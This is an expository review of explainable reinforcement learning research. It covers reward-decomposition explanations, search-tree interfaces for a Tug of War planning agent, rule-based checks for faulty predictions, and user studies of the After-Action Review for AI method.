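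The most important control may be the one that lets users choose which alternative action to compare. Khan's group showed 37 computer science students recommendations from the course adviser, three of which had computed explanations. In 59% of the 111 responses, students said they understood the explanation without further information. Many of those who wanted more asked for figures on other actions to compare. Students also kept asking why one action was better than another, especially when they would have chosen differently, and Khan's group extended the system to answer that question.

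In 69% of the responses in the same study, students wanted something extra, but mostly they wanted the adviser to consider their interests, their career plans and the difficulty of the courses. A chart of the existing program's reasons could not have provided that, so a request for information does not always call for a longer explanation.

In Tug of War, an interface could suggest alternative purchases. The purchase with the second-highest Q-value may be nearly the same as the top one, such as seven Marine buildings instead of eight. The best purchase for the other lane, or the best one that saves money for a pylon, would probably teach the user more. Users should also be able to enter the purchase they would have made.

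Finally, users need a way to move from a summary to its details. They could start with the MSX and the largest drawbacks, open a group to see its features, and then open one feature to see the two predictions behind its contribution. In the example of the eight Marine buildings, they would first see the lane, then the Immortals, then the damage the agent expects with each purchase.

Juozapaitis and colleagues had already built a simple interface for much smaller agents. A user loads one or more agents and a recorded game, steps through the game, and picks any two actions to compare. The researchers used it to examine an agent that lands a spacecraft. In one position near the landing pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, the interface's bars showed that the agent's preferences depended almost entirely on speed and distance from the pad. Designers had added rewards for these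 only to help the agent learn.

In another agent, the researchers noticed large positive predictions for rewards that could only be negative, such as a penalty for speed. They traced the error to the program that adjusted the network's weights, which had produced small positive values early in training that later updates could build on. A total Q-value would probably have hidden the error. These discoveries show that checking an agent's predictions can help its developers, who know what the numbers should look like.

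### Sound explanations of false predictions

A contribution is only as accurate as the predictions used to calculate it. As the previous section noted, the 131-feature agent sometimes predicts a negative number of surviving units. Suppose it predicts −2 surviving Marines for one purchase and 1 for another. The calculation uses the difference of 3 like any other, and the explanation is still sound. An interface can flag impossible values automatically, but it can't detect a prediction that is plausible but wrong, such as the overestimate of the top-lane attack.

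Users can look for such errors by comparing related positions. Lin and colleagues tried this in Cart Pole. When the cart was close to the right edge of its track, the agent pushed it left, and the largest contribution came from the danger of the edge. They then reversed the sign of every number in the state, which put the cart close to the left edge. The agent should now have pushed right, but it pushed left again, and the main contribution came from the angle of the pole. It had not learned how dangerous the left edge was, presumably because it had rarely been there in training. A Tug of War user could run a similar test by swapping the two lanes.

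Contributions also depend on the alternative, so the feature that matters most can differ between comparisons. In the multiplication example, the rejected action had predictions (1, 1), and x₁ contributed more than x₂. Suppose the same preferred action, (3, 2), is compared with an alternative whose predictions are (2, 0.5). This alternative also has a value of 1, so the gap is still 5, but x₁ now contributes 1.25 and x₂ contributes 3.75.

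This dependence on the baseline is a familiar complaint about integrated gradients. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) points out that every choice of baseline brings in assumptions, and that it is often hard to say what a neutral input would be. Sarpong and Commey reply that different baselines correspond to different questions, so the dependence is a fault only when researchers leave their baseline unstated or present one result as definitive. This defence suits the Tug of War agent well, because a person who asks "why Marines rather than Banelings?" has named the baseline. The interface only has to show the alternative's name next to the chart, so that nobody reads the bars as the agent's general priorities.

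Halfway along the path between the two actions, the combining function receives a blend of the predictions for eight Marine buildings and those for five Baneling buildings. Perhaps no purchase would produce that combination, so the network may never have trained on anything like it. The contributions still add up, but some of the weights may reflect how the network behaves in situations that can't occur.

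Contributions also don't reliably predict what would happen if a feature changed. In the original multiplication example, x₂ contributes 2 of the 5 points, but removing its advantage would shrink the gap to 2 rather than 3. The preferred action would then have predictions (3, 1) and a value of 3, compared with 1 for the alternative.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result about methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients. A method is linear if, when features don't interact, each one gets the credit it would get alone. For a sufficiently flexible class of models, which includes ordinary neural networks, no rule for interpreting these methods' attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the output responds when a feature changes. A positive contribution doesn't imply that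 raising the feature a little would raise the output.

This is a worst-case result, so a particular network may do better, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. Contributions can still account for the gap between two fixed actions. To answer questions about changes, the researchers recommend rerunning the model with different inputs.

That would be easy to offer in Tug of War. A user who wonders whether six Marine buildings would have been enough could select that purchase and see its predictions and Q-value, which the agent has already computed to make its choice. This is safer than letting users change one prediction by hand, because damage, survival and income depend on each other and the altered predictions might not match any purchase.

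### Do comparisons help people?

Lin and colleagues did not test their explanations on users. They assume people will understand an agent better by comparing its choice with an alternative, which is how people often explain things to each other. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested a version of this assumption and got a discouraging result.

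Their participants had to predict the next move of a player called Bob in a maze. They first memorised the simple rule of another player, Alice, who moves up in one half of the maze and down in the other, and stays put if something blocks her way. Each explanation of Bob was a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that leads to an answer. In a complete explanation every answer was a move, while in a contrastive explanation some answers were "same as Alice", so the participant had to recall what Alice would do. Both kinds came in small trees, with four or five possible answers, and large ones, with nine or ten.

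The researchers recruited 87 people online and excluded 36 who failed the practice questions, which left 51. Each person answered eight questions, one for each combination of sizes with each kind of explanation.

| Sizes of the two explanations | Response time | Perceived difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Both small | No significant difference | Complete easier |
| Complete small, contrastive large | Complete faster | Complete easier |
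| Both large | Complete faster | No significant difference |
| Complete large, contrastive small | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The contrastive explanations never did significantly better on either measure, even when they were about half the size. Accuracy was generally high and did not differ significantly. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's rule in mind may have taken extra effort. People had not forgotten the rule, since 98% answered a question about it correctly halfway through that part of the experiment.

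Participants in this task compared whole policies, whereas a Tug of War user compares two purchases in one position. They also had to work out only what Bob would do, not why, and the complete tree showed them the answer. An interface for Tug of War can avoid the memory problem by keeping both purchases on the screen. But the result is still a good reason to let users see the predictions for the agent's chosen purchase alone before they compare it with anything.

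A complete explanation of the Tug of War agent would be far too large to compete with a contrastive one. Narayanan's group expect contrastive explanations to do relatively better when complete ones become very difficult to follow. Their experiment could not test this, because they kept every tree small enough to fit on a screen.

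## An interface for exploring the agent's search tree

The Tug of War agents described so far go straight from a position to a score for each purchase. The Oregon State researchers also built the planning agent mentioned earlier, which first searches a tree of possible purchases by both players. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues explain in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* that they made this change because they suspected the tank agent's lack of a coherent model of its own world had made it hard for people to form a coherent picture of the agent.

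### How the planning agent chooses

Lam and colleagues gave the agent three learned parts:

- The *transition model* takes a position and one purchase by each player, and predicts the position 30 seconds later.
- The *action ranker* gives every possible purchase a quick score.
- The *state evaluator* estimates the chance of winning from a position.

The agent's design resembles that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. But unlike AlphaZero, which is given the exact rules of its games, this agent has to learn from experience what a purchase leads to.

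At each decision point, the ranker keeps the 20 most promising purchases for the agent and the 10 most promising for the enemy. The transition model predicts a position for each of the 20 × 10 = 200 combinations. From each position, the agent considers 5 more purchases of its own and 3 by the enemy. That gives up to 200 × 15 = 3,000 final positions, called *leaves*, one minute into the future. The evaluator scores each leaf, and the agent works backwards from those scores using the standard *minimax* method, which assumes the enemy always makes the reply that hurts the agent most.

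In a small example tree, the agent chooses between Marine and Baneling buildings, the enemy chooses between Immortal and Baneling buildings, and the search stops after one wave. The numbers are invented and represent the agent's estimated chances of winning.

| Agent buys | Enemy buys Immortals | Enemy buys Banelings | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marines | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Banelings | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

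Marines have the higher average, but the agent buys Banelings because their worst case is better. In the real tree, each of the four estimates would come from the same calculation one wave later. The path on which both players make their best choices, here Banelings answered by Immortals, is the *principal variation*.

Minimax is a cautious choice for this game. The two players commit to their purchases at the same time, so a real enemy can't see the agent's purchase first and then pick the most damaging reply.

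The example also shows that one wrong leaf score can change the agent's decision. If the evaluator scored Marines against Banelings at 0.60 instead of 0.40, the worst case for Marines would rise to 0.60 and the agent would buy them.

The ranker and the evaluator are the same neural network, which learned by playing against earlier versions of itself for two days. The value of a position is the score of the best purchase available there. An error in this network can therefore affect both which purchases the agent examines and how it judges the results.

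The network outputs a separate probability for each way the game can end, such as the loss of a particular base. So even Tug of War's single reward can be divided by how a player wins, though not by the damage or income that led to the win.

### What the user sees

A user starts with a replay of a game and can play it, pause it or jump to any decision point on a timeline. At each decision, a chart lists the 20 purchases the agent considered, from best to worst, with the estimated chance of winning for each. A button then opens the agent's search tree.

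The tree starts with the current position on the left and runs to the right. At first it contains only the principal variation. The user can add the next-best purchase at any point, extend a line to its full depth, or move lines next to each other to compare them. Each predicted position appears as a small picture of the map with the units in their lanes. Each base has a health bar that shows remaining health in green and expected damage in red. Small house-shaped boxes between the pictures show what each player buys.

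In one example, the best line starts with one Marine building and one Immortal building in the top lane, and the agent estimates an 88.8% chance of winning by destroying the enemy's top base. The user can open the fourth-best line, which has a different purchase and an estimate of 84.0%, and compare the two predicted futures picture by picture.

Dodge, Anderson and colleagues call the full tree a sound and complete explanation of a decision, but no one could read all of its 3,000 leaves. Lam and colleagues don't ask users to read the whole tree. They argue that minimax itself is reliable, so any bad move must come from a mistake in one of the learned parts, which a person can find by checking individual steps.

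### Four hours with 13 lost games

Five people tried the interface in the group's first case study. Three were the system's main software developers, and two had designed the agent and its training. They worked together for about four hours over several sessions, looking for flaws in 13 games the agent had lost.

They soon gave up on the opening moves. A strong agent can recover from almost any early mistake, so its estimates for the 20 purchases were nearly identical. They had more success with decisions just before a sudden drop in the estimated chance of winning, and with decisions where the estimates varied widely across purchases.

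Several of the flaws they found break basic rules of the game:

- **A base regained health.** The agent predicted that its bottom base would be almost destroyed at decision 39 and healthier at decision 40. Bases can't recover in Tug of War.
- **Units appeared from nowhere.** The agent predicted two enemy Immortals in a lane where the enemy had no building to produce them.
- **One lane affected the other.** In two branches, both players bought only for the top lane, but the predicted number of Marines in the bottom lane differed.
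- **Play continued after a loss.** The agent predicted that its bottom base would have about zero health at decision 26, which should end the game. The tree continued to decision 27 anyway and gave the agent some chance of winning from there. Minimax then passed that chance back to the purchase at the start of the line.

They also found two nearly identical lines of play with very different forecasts. In one, the agent predicted it would win by destroying the enemy's top base, and in the other by destroying the bottom one.

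The agent's habit of playing on after a loss doesn't quite fit the argument that only the learned parts can be wrong. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that the search procedure could have treated a base with almost no health as destroyed and stopped there. A user who checked only the predictions might blame the wrong part of the program.

Most of these flaws are easy to state as general rules, so the group wrote a script to look for recovering bases in every tree from six lost games. In four of the six, the agent had predicted a recovery, sometimes of more than 10%, shortly before it lost. The original example was therefore not an isolated case. To show that the error caused the defeats, the group would need to know how often it also occurs in games the agent wins, and whether the agent would have bought something else without it.

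The case study is a fair test of whether any user can find flaws by exploring the search tree. But its five users had built the agent or the interface, and they knew which parts of the tree came from which network.

### Checking every tree with a rule

In *Beyond Value* (2022), Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues turned the script into a general tool. They adapted CheckList, a method for testing language software in which people write general rules that generate thousands of test cases. The new version stores every tree from a game in a database and turns each rule into a search for violations. It supports three kinds of rule:

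- *Static state rules* concern a single position. For example, there should be no Immortals on the map if nobody has a building that makes them.
- *Transition rules* compare a position with the one predicted to follow it, as in the rule that a base's health can't go up.
- *Symmetry rules* compare the agent's predictions before and after a swap. If the two lanes change places, the chance of winning should stay about the same. The program makes the swapped positions itself and runs the networks on them.

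The interface has a box for entering a rule, a bar chart of the number of violations at each decision, and the search tree, with the positions that break the rule highlighted in yellow. A user can write a rule, see from the chart that the violations are concentrated in a few decisions, and open the trees for those decisions to look at examples.

The developers tested it on one lost game with 29 decisions and 103,520 predicted transitions. In 26,540 of these, about a quarter, the health of the enemy's top base wrongly went up. The same error occurred 2,403 times for the agent's own top base. A third rule found 663 predicted positions with Immortals that no building could have produced, 611 of them at the final decision. The equivalent rule for Banelings found only two. The developers suggest that the agent learned more about Banelings because it buys them more often.

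This agent still won 80% to 90% of its games against various opponents that don't plan. Perhaps many of the errors are small, or affect all the purchases about equally and so don't change their ranking. In one example from the interface, a base's health rose from 1,991 to 1,994 points, which would hardly change a decision. A developer can use the number of violations to decide where to look, but not to judge how much harm the flaw does.

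Seven graduate students who had taken a course on reinforcement learning then tried the tool. None had seen the game or the agent before. After a 30-minute tutorial, they spent the rest of a two-hour session writing as many rules as they could. The researchers judged that 98 of the 126 rules followed logically from the game, 12 described things that should usually be true, and 16 were mistaken. About two thirds of the valid rules were not variations on the examples the students had received.

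One student wrote 41 valid rules, mostly checks that a number stayed within its limits, while another wrote only 13 but covered ten different kinds of violation. A third wrote that if a base has no health left, its owner should have no chance of winning in that lane. The agent broke this rule too. This is essentially the flaw of playing on after a loss, but this time someone who had never worked on the agent described it.

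Lam and colleagues judged whether the rules were valid, but don't report how many exposed a new flaw. The tool also works only if people can read the positions the agent searches. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, searches positions represented in a code it has learned, so nobody could write a rule about base health for it. Like the automatic check for impossible values discussed earlier, these rules can also miss a prediction that is plausible but wrong.

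### A deep tree or only its top layer

In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) tested a version of the tree on people who knew strategy games but had never taken a class in AI. In the second of their two studies, 22 Oregon State students watched a game that the agent won and examined seven of its decisions. For each one, they predicted what would happen, watched the replay, spent two minutes with the explanation, and answered a fixed series of review questions.

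Half of the users had a deep tree that initially showed the agent's five best purchases, the enemy's most damaging reply to each and the predicted position that followed. The best line continued for a second wave, and users could extend the others. The other half saw only the top layer, which showed the current position and the agent's possible purchases with their estimated outcomes. They could add more purchases to the display but could not see what would follow from them. An agent that doesn't plan could provide only this top layer. Since both groups watched the same agent make the same choices, any difference between the groups should come from the display or from chance.

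The researchers had usable screen recordings for 21 people. Ten of these, five from each group, did nothing with the tree except pan and zoom. The article lists the actions of ten others:

| | Top layer only (5 people) | Deep tree (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Added a purchase | 155 | 68 |
| Extended a line into the future | not available | 50 |
| Moved a box | 17 | 2 |

Extending a line added five boxes to the screen, and adding a purchase added one. The five active users of the deep tree therefore opened about 318 extra boxes, roughly twice as many as the other five. One of these active users added 46 of the group's 68 purchases. People mostly extended lines in the order the interface ranked them, starting with the second-best purchase. Four of them opened several futures at once until the screen was full before looking it over.

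The researchers also counted how often people's written answers drew on the explanation. They included a statement only if it was about the agent's reasoning and came from the tree, not from the replay or the person's own knowledge of the game.

| Type of statement | Top layer only | Deep tree |
|---|---|---|
| Observation taken directly from the tree | 7 | 23 |
| Conclusion about how the agent works | 9 | 16 |
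| Report of a flaw or of something confusing | 4 | 9 |
| **Total** | **20** | **48** |

These statements came from 10 of the 11 people with the deep tree and 5 of the 11 with the top layer. If the display made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 6% of the time. A deeper tree also gives people more to write about. Dodge and colleagues note that they did not measure whether people's understanding was accurate.

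The two groups reported different kinds of flaw, which may matter more than the totals. In all four reports from the top-layer group, participants disagreed with the agent's strategy, for example by asking why it hadn't bought anything. Some people with the deep tree checked specific predictions against what happened next. One noticed that the agent kept predicting an attack on the bottom lane, and another that it still predicted it would win by destroying the enemy's top base.

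Some of these reports need careful reading, because the tree shows the reply that the agent considers most damaging, and an enemy that does something else hasn't necessarily proved the agent wrong. One participant, for example, wrote that the enemy had outsmarted the agent, which had prepared for Marines and then faced Marines and Banelings together. The predicted position is a fairer test of the agent when both players make the purchases shown in the tree, and an interface could highlight those cases.

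People could also read too much into the tree. In the first of the two studies, 11 students worked with paper drawings of it, and several became certain that they knew the agent's long-term plan. One was sure that the agent was trying to destroy the enemy's bottom base. The drawings could not have shown such a plan, because the agent looks only two decisions ahead.

### More information, but less mental demand

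Fifteen of the 22 students in the second study also filled in a standard workload questionnaire. The table gives the median score on each scale, and a higher score means more of what that scale measures.

| | Top layer only | Deep tree |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 14.5 | 11 |
| Effort | 15.5 | 13 |
| Frustration | 3 | 9 |

In the tank experiment, people who saw more information took longer and seemed overloaded. Here, the people with less information reported more mental demand and effort, but less frustration. Perhaps those who saw only the top layer had to work out the consequences of each purchase themselves, while those who saw the deep tree had the consequences on screen but struggled with the display. Some participants couldn't remember which shape stood for which unit, and one complained that looking from box to box took time because the boxes were so far apart.

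With only about seven or eight people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. The questionnaire also covered the whole session, including the predictions and the review questions, so its results don't isolate the effect of the tree.

### For many users, the first view is the only view

Lin and colleagues recommended letting users explore predictions on demand. Study Two suggests that about half of users may not explore at all, even when given a tutorial and asked to assess the agent. The ten people who didn't explore saw only a static view of a tree that was too large to fit on the screen.

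The two-minute limit probably discouraged some of them from exploring, and someone investigating a serious failure would have more time and reason to look. But newspaper readers, who have no time limit, behave similarly. Gregor Aisch (2017), in *In Defense of Interactive Graphics*, reports that about 85% of readers did not click a prominent button in a couple of New York Times graphics. Aisch advises against hiding anything crucial behind a click, but defends interaction for the readers who want it. When the newspaper added pop-up details to its charts of European elections, keen readers checked the party names and vote shares and found a record number of errors. A developer wants similar scrutiny from users of a search tree, and a small minority of curious people may be enough to provide it.

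In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that shows alternative analyses by an AI data-analysis agent without waiting for the user to ask. Two reasonable analyses of the same data can give opposite answers, for example about whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. The 48 participants gave their own estimate, looked at the agent's work, and estimated again. Each person did this once with a single analysis and once with either three or nine.

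People who saw one analysis tended to move towards its result, and they rarely suggested a specific alternative when asked what they would try next. With several analyses on screen, people gave extreme results about 0.28 less weight on a scale from 0 (ignoring a result) to 1 (adopting it completely). They also took over two minutes longer and reported more mental load. Showing nine analyses had little clear advantage over showing three.

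The researchers always chose the most extreme result for the single view, so the experiment probably exaggerates the danger of an ordinary single view. But their choice of the lowest, middle and highest results for the view of three is useful for Tug of War. The Tug of War tree opened with the five purchases the agent rated highest, which may be nearly the same. At one decision, the agent gave every purchase in the chart a 100% chance of winning. One student in the paper study asked to see the choice with the least chance of winning as well as the one with the greatest.

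The Oregon State group redesigned its own opening view differently. In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues doubt that free exploration suits people who don't know how the agent works. Their version starts with charts of the whole game, including each base's health and the agent's estimates over time, so that users can pick a decision worth examining. The tree then shows the chosen purchase with a one-sentence summary, such as a 99.3% chance of winning if the agent buys four Marines, and collapses most of the other purchases.

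Tabatabai and colleagues illustrate the design with an imaginary user, Jane. She sees the agent's estimates start to swing wildly, opens that decision, and finds two purchases that differ by a single Marine. The agent gives one a 98.7% chance of winning and the other 0.5%. The trained agent really has this flaw, but Jane is imagined opening exactly the parts of the tree that reveal it. About half of the real users in Study Two opened nothing, so with this design they would not have seen the second purchase's predicted future.

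### Asking for a kind of action

Several people in Study Two asked why the agent left money unspent near the end of the game, a question they couldn't easily answer by opening more boxes. One wrote, "Why didn't AI use all remaining resources?"

These players recognise spending everything as a kind of move, but the agent has no such category and scores each purchase separately. The purchases that use up the money are scattered through the list or missing from it. The user wants to know whether *any* of them would have been better than saving, so a single example wouldn't answer the question. Dodge and colleagues suggest a search tool that would find every such purchase.

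The database behind *Beyond Value* already supports similar searches for flaws. The cheapest building costs 50 minerals, so a user could ask for every purchase that leaves less than 50, and the interface could show the best of them next to the agent's choice. Few people will write a database query, so most would need ready-made buttons such as "spend everything", "defend the top lane" or "save for a pylon".

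The harder problem is that the tree keeps only 20 of the agent's purchases, out of what may be thousands. If the ranker dropped every purchase that spends everything, a search for them would find nothing. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible solution, a program that checks whether the recorded tree contains enough evidence to answer a question and, if it doesn't, has the agent search further from the relevant position.

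Lu and colleagues have so far tried the program on 21 questions about a small grid world in which an agent crosses slippery ice. Using a hand-written rule and with a person involved, the program correctly judged every time whether the tree held enough evidence. But it identified the action each question was about in only 15 cases. The ice world has only four actions, so identifying the action would probably be much harder in Tug of War, unless users picked the purchase from a menu. They did not evaluate the extra search separately and have not yet tested the program with users.

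An extra search also changes what the explanation means, because its results played no part in the agent's decision. Suppose a user asks about ten Marine buildings, and the new branch gives that option a 60% chance of winning, against 70% for the agent's choice. The 60% may be a good estimate, but the agent passed over the option because the ranker's quick score put it outside the top 20. A sound answer would give that reason first and label the new branch as calculated after the user asked.

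## Guiding users with a fixed series of questions

A tool that searches further from any position the user picks helps only people who know where to look. Many participants in the Oregon State studies didn't, and about half of those who tried the interactive tree only panned and zoomed. In a 2021 overview of their research, Dodge and colleagues describe how such behaviour changed their plans. They had already compared explanations in the tank game, found that none was clearly best, and moved on to building the planning agent. But people looking at its search tree had to work out how to study the agent while also trying to understand it. The researchers came to think that devising a method took much of the participants' energy, so they decided to supply one.

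### A debriefing method from the US Army

The US Army devised the after-action review in the mid-1970s to debrief soldiers after training. A leader restates the aims of the exercise and asks open questions about what happened. The group agrees on an account, discusses what went wrong and plans what to do differently. Hospitals, transport services and fire crews have since adopted versions of it. Dodge and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 61 studies that found a moderate average benefit. In those studies, however, people were reviewing other people, who can answer questions about their reasons.

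*After-Action Review for AI* (AAR/AI, pronounced "arf-eye") is meant for one person, the assessor, who is judging an agent. A facilitator leads the assessor through seven steps:

1. The facilitator explains the game and how the assessment will work.
2. The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve.
3. Before a decision, the assessor writes down what should happen next.
4. The assessor watches the game and describes what did happen.
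5. The assessor explains why it happened, with the help of the agent's explanation.
6. The assessor suggests changes to the agent's decision.
7. After the last decision, the assessor sums up what they have learned about the agent.

The assessor repeats steps 3 to 6 for each decision under review. Suppose enemy Immortals are approaching the top base in Tug of War. The assessor writes that the agent should buy Marines there, then watches it buy Banelings for the bottom lane. The search tree shows that the agent predicts the damaged top base will regain health, which the rules don't allow. The assessor can now write that the agent should have defended the top lane and that its prediction about the base needs fixing.

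Writing down an expectation first is supposed to stop people from just accepting whatever the agent does. Education researchers have found that students learn better when they explain material to themselves, and the Oregon State group hoped for a similar effect but did not test this step separately.

### Eleven people with paper drawings

In *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”*, Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020) tried the process on 11 students who knew strategy games but had never taken an AI class. After a tutorial, each student worked alone with a facilitator for about 50 minutes. The game had 22 decisions, and the facilitator stopped to ask the questions eight times, usually after every third decision. The students thought aloud, noted anything good, bad or interesting on index cards, and looked at paper drawings of the search tree.

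Many participants liked the structure. One said it "directed me towards what I should be paying attention to". Another found it unhelpful, but only because they felt their gaming experience had already taught them how the agent behaved. Some also complained that the questions were repetitive.

The researchers sorted the answers into Lim and Dey's question types and found a wide range. Reasons for an action made up 107 of the 750 coded items (14%). When pairs of players had watched a supposed AI without any set questions, only 7% of their questions to each other were about reasons for an action. This comparison makes the process look more effective than it is, because someone who has just been asked "why" will naturally give a reason. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the questions may explain part of the pattern.

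They also graded the students on Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to describe learning in six levels, from remembering facts to creating a new point of view. All 11 students reached the fifth level, evaluation, at least once. But the grades measured how deeply students thought, not how accurately, so a student could reach a high level with a mistaken judgement.

Some students did make confident mistakes. Several read long-term plans into a tree that covered only two decisions ahead. One of them told Mai and colleagues that the agent had "a whole game plan from the beginning", and pointed to its growing number of troops in the bottom lane. That pattern was visible in the game itself, so the tree was not the only cause of the mistake.

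The questions may have contributed too. The students had to give reasons at every stop, and they were usually explaining three rounds of play with a tree that covered two, so a student who wanted to explain all three had to go beyond the tree. It might help to let people answer that the explanation doesn't contain the reason.

### Sixty-five people and ten faults

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) tested whether AAR/AI improves an assessment. The researchers recruited 65 people with at least ten hours of experience in strategy games and no training in AI, and randomly assigned 33 to use AAR/AI and 32 to work without it. Everyone took part online, in sessions of about two hours.

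Both groups watched the same game, knowing that the agent would lose, and looked for "problems" in its reasoning at the 8th and 15th decision points. They could spend between 10 and 40 minutes on each. Both groups saw the same part of the search tree, which covered five of the 20 purchases the agent had considered: the best two, the middle one and the worst two. They could zoom in or collapse parts of the tree, but couldn't open new branches.

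The material users saw contained ten known faults, five at each of two decisions. In one, the agent predicted 21 Marines in a lane where it had only four Marine buildings. In another, it made the familiar mistake of continuing to play after losing a base.

A participant could earn one point for marking a fault's location and up to one more for describing it, for a maximum of 20 points. *Recall* is the share of the 20 points a participant earned. *Precision* is those points divided by the most they could have earned with the number of reports they filed. For example, someone who files eight reports, locates and describes two faults, and only locates a third earns five points. Their recall is 5/20, or 0.25, and their precision is 5/16, or about 0.31. Reporting the same fault again earns nothing and lowers precision.

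| Average per person | With AAR/AI | Without AAR/AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problem reports | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Precision | 0.179 | 0.116 |

The difference in recall is large and very unlikely to be due to chance (p < .0001). The evidence for a difference in precision is much weaker (p = .046). The guided group filed about 2.1 times as many reports, and each report earned about 1.5 times as much credit on average, so the group's recall was roughly three times as high. People who report more problems usually also make more false reports, so it's encouraging that precision did not fall.

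Khanna and colleagues write that guided participants were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault. Their figure is an odds ratio, which can be much larger than the ratio of the two probabilities. For example, if 40% of one group and 10% of another find a fault, the odds ratio is 6, but people in the first group are four times as likely to find it.

For each of the ten faults, more people in the guided group found it than in the other group. The guided group also did better on both parts of the agent that contained faults, the network that predicts positions and the network that estimates the chance of winning.

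Alan Fern, who led the project, said in Oregon State University's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* that success varied widely when people explored freely. The article credits AAR/AI with greater consistency. Recall did vary less in the guided group relative to each group's average, but its standard deviation was higher, at 0.160 compared with 0.105. The difference was clearer in the number of reports, since every guided participant filed at least nine and three quarters of the other group filed fewer than that.

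### What the experiment isolates

The article attributes the difference to AAR/AI, but the guided group's version of it included several things at once:

- **Extra questions.** After watching each decision, guided participants also explained why the agent had made it and what they would change. They answered similar questions about every problem they reported.
- **A fixed way of searching.** They could start with any row of the tree, but had to finish it before moving to another. The other group could move around freely.
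- **Labels.** They could give each problem a label of their own, such as "health prediction".

They also spent significantly more time on both decisions. Everyone in the comparison group predicted the agent's purchase and then described what it had done, so they already completed the first half of the loop. The experiment therefore shows that the full process worked better than part of it, but not which of the additions mattered.

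Much of the result could come from the rule about rows rather than from the questions, even though the questions are central to the method. The faults were spread across the tree, and a person who explores it freely can easily miss a whole row. Working through the rows in turn might also improve precision, if it stops people from reporting the same fault twice. A third group that had to finish each row but answered no extra questions would have shown how much this rule contributes.

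The evidence on labels is only suggestive. People who used labels about the game, the AI or arithmetic tended to score higher, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.54. The researchers suggest that naming a problem helped people see patterns. But people who found more faults also had more to name, and those who understood the agent better may have chosen better labels. In 70 cases, guided participants marked a possible problem and then labelled it as fine, so their number of reports may overstate how many faults they believed they had found.

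The guided group did not report a significantly higher workload, even though they took longer and wrote more. Fourteen of the 65 people didn't fill in the workload questionnaire, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

### Why most of the faults went unfound

Even with guidance, people earned less than a quarter of the available points, even though the faults were easier to see than most real ones. All ten faults were based on errors the trained agent had made, but the researchers exaggerated nine of them because participants in pilot tests rarely spotted the subtle ones.

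The researchers left only one fault unaltered. In three lines of play, both players made the same purchases for the top lane, but the agent predicted one fewer Marine in one of them. Nobody in the comparison group found this fault, although at least one guided participant did. People would probably find an even smaller share of the faults in an unaltered agent.

Khanna and colleagues point to the time limit as a likely reason for the low scores. They also deliberately left "fault" undefined and told participants, "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem." A sensible criticism of the agent's strategy would therefore not count as correct unless it was one of the ten faults. The agent makes so many errors that participants may also have reported real ones that weren't on the list, so a precision of 0.179 doesn't mean that more than 80% of the reports were wrong.

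In the experiment, the researchers also chose the decisions for users to review, picking two that contained faults and cutting the tree down to a part that included them. At the minimum of ten minutes per decision, reviewing a full game of 40 decisions would take six hours and 40 minutes.

A program may be better than a person at finding these particular faults. The researchers originally found candidates by running scripts that looked for broken game rules, much like the rule-checking tool described earlier. A person is more useful for noticing kinds of errors that nobody has written a rule for yet.

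### Ranking six damaged agents

Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, used AAR/AI for a different task. Ten people, aged 20 to 68, had up to two hours to rank six agents from best to worst. The agents played a version of tic-tac-toe on a nine-by-four board, in which four in a row wins.

The researchers trained one agent and made "mutants" of it by adding random noise to one layer of its neural network. They chose five mutants of different strengths and established the true ranking with a tournament in which each pair played 1,000 games. Participants could watch games between any two agents and switch among three charts of how an agent had scored the squares. They answered the AAR/AI questions after each game instead of after each decision. The researchers dropped the question about what was supposed to happen, because the answer would always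 be that the agent was supposed to win.

Two people ranked all six agents perfectly, which a random ranking has a 1 in 720 chance of doing. On average, each person's ranking was off by a total of 3.8 places across the six agents, compared with about 11.7 for random rankings. Seven people placed the best agent correctly and seven placed the worst correctly, but the two in the middle were much harder to place.

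We can't tell how much AAR/AI helped, because everyone used it. Participants could also learn a lot just by seeing who won. The four people who watched many games briefly, including the two with perfect rankings, had an average error of 2, compared with 5.6 for the five who studied fewer games in depth. When asked what had helped them in the explanation, those who watched many games often left the answer blank or wrote "Nothing".

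The fixed questions probably hindered one participant. This person opened a game for each agent, moved every game forward by two decisions, compared the charts and repeated the cycle, switching between agents 357 times. The method was careful because it compared the agents at the same stage and against the same opponent, and it helped the participant reject a mistaken idea about what a steep line on one chart meant. The natural time to stop and think was after each cycle, but the questions appeared at the end of each game. Dodge and colleagues conclude that designers need ways to fit the questions to the user's own strategy.

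### Fixed questions or free exploration?

Lin and colleagues wanted users to explore predictions flexibly and on demand, but the comparison group in the 65-person experiment had little chance to do this. They could choose the order in which they examined a small part of the tree, but not which purchases to compare or which decision to review. The result is therefore much stronger evidence against leaving people without a method than against letting them choose their own questions.

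Choice matters most to users who arrive with a question. Someone who wants to know why the agent left money unspent gains little from checking every row for impossible numbers of Marines. People also differ in what they find useful. In the ranking study, no single chart suited most participants. One of the two people with perfect rankings drew a chart of the results so far to decide which games to watch next, an approach the designer of a standard form could not have anticipated.

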